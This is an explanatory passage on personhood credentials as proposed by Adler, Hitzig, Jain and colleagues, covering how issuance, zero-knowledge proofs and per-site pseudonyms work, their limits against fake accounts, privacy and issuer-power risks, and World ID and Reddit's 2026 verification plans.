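Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed a more ambitious check in *Personhood credentials* (2024). A personhood credential is a digital token that shows its holder is a real person without revealing which person. The proposal has two main requirements. An issuer must give each person only one credential, and nobody should be able to connect a person's activity on different sites, even if the sites and the issuer share their records. A typical version would work as follows:

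1. A person visits an issuer, such as a government office, and proves that they exist and have not already enrolled. The issuer might check a passport or scan part of the body.
2. The person's phone creates a secret key and a matching public key. The issuer adds the public key to its list of enrolled people, while the secret key stays on the phone.
3. When a forum asks for proof, the phone uses a "zero-knowledge proof", a cryptographic method that shows it holds a secret key matching some entry on the list without showing which one.
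4. The phone also gives the forum a pseudonym calculated from the secret key and the forum's name. The same person always gets the same pseudonym there, but a different one on every other site.

The last step is pseudonym = H(k, s), where k is the secret key, s identifies the site and H is a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. A forum that allows one account per pseudonym can therefore stop a banned member from returning under a new name without learning who that member is.

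This would help the library board more than any label. Fifty hostile comments from fifty credentialed accounts would have required roughly fifty people, not one resident with a chatbot. The limit is approximate because one person might obtain three accounts if the forum accepted credentials from three issuers, and people could sell or lend their credentials.

A credential would not show who wrote a comment or whether they meant it. A verified resident could paste in a chatbot's attack on public libraries, or write a parody of such an attack, and the forum would confirm only that a real person held the account. After passing the check, an account owner could also let an AI agent use the account.

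The privacy protection has limits too. An issuer that scans bodies or passports has to handle sensitive data, even if it never learns where people use their credentials. Anyone who stole a secret key could work out its owner's pseudonym on every site and link accounts meant to stay separate. Someone's writing style or personal stories might identify them even if no key is stolen.

Adler and colleagues discuss the danger that issuers would gain too much power. A government that was the only issuer could shut a critic out of much of the internet by refusing them a credential. People without documents, a smartphone or a nearby office could be excluded unintentionally. These risks would be smaller if people could choose among several issuers and sites kept some spaces open to everyone, but each additional issuer makes it easier for one person to hold several credentials.

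The best-known system of this kind is World ID, from a company co-founded by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. People enrol by letting a metal sphere called the Orb photograph their irises, and more than ten million have done so. In 2024 Spain ordered a temporary halt to this data collection, and Hong Kong's privacy commissioner told the project to stop scanning faces and irises there.

When Reddit announced its checks in March 2026, it was considering World ID as one option. Its members may not welcome the idea. Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian agreed that something had to be done about fake content but did not know "how to sell face-scanning to redditors", according to Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem* (2026). He was talking about Face ID, which is far less intrusive than visiting an Orb to get a World ID.
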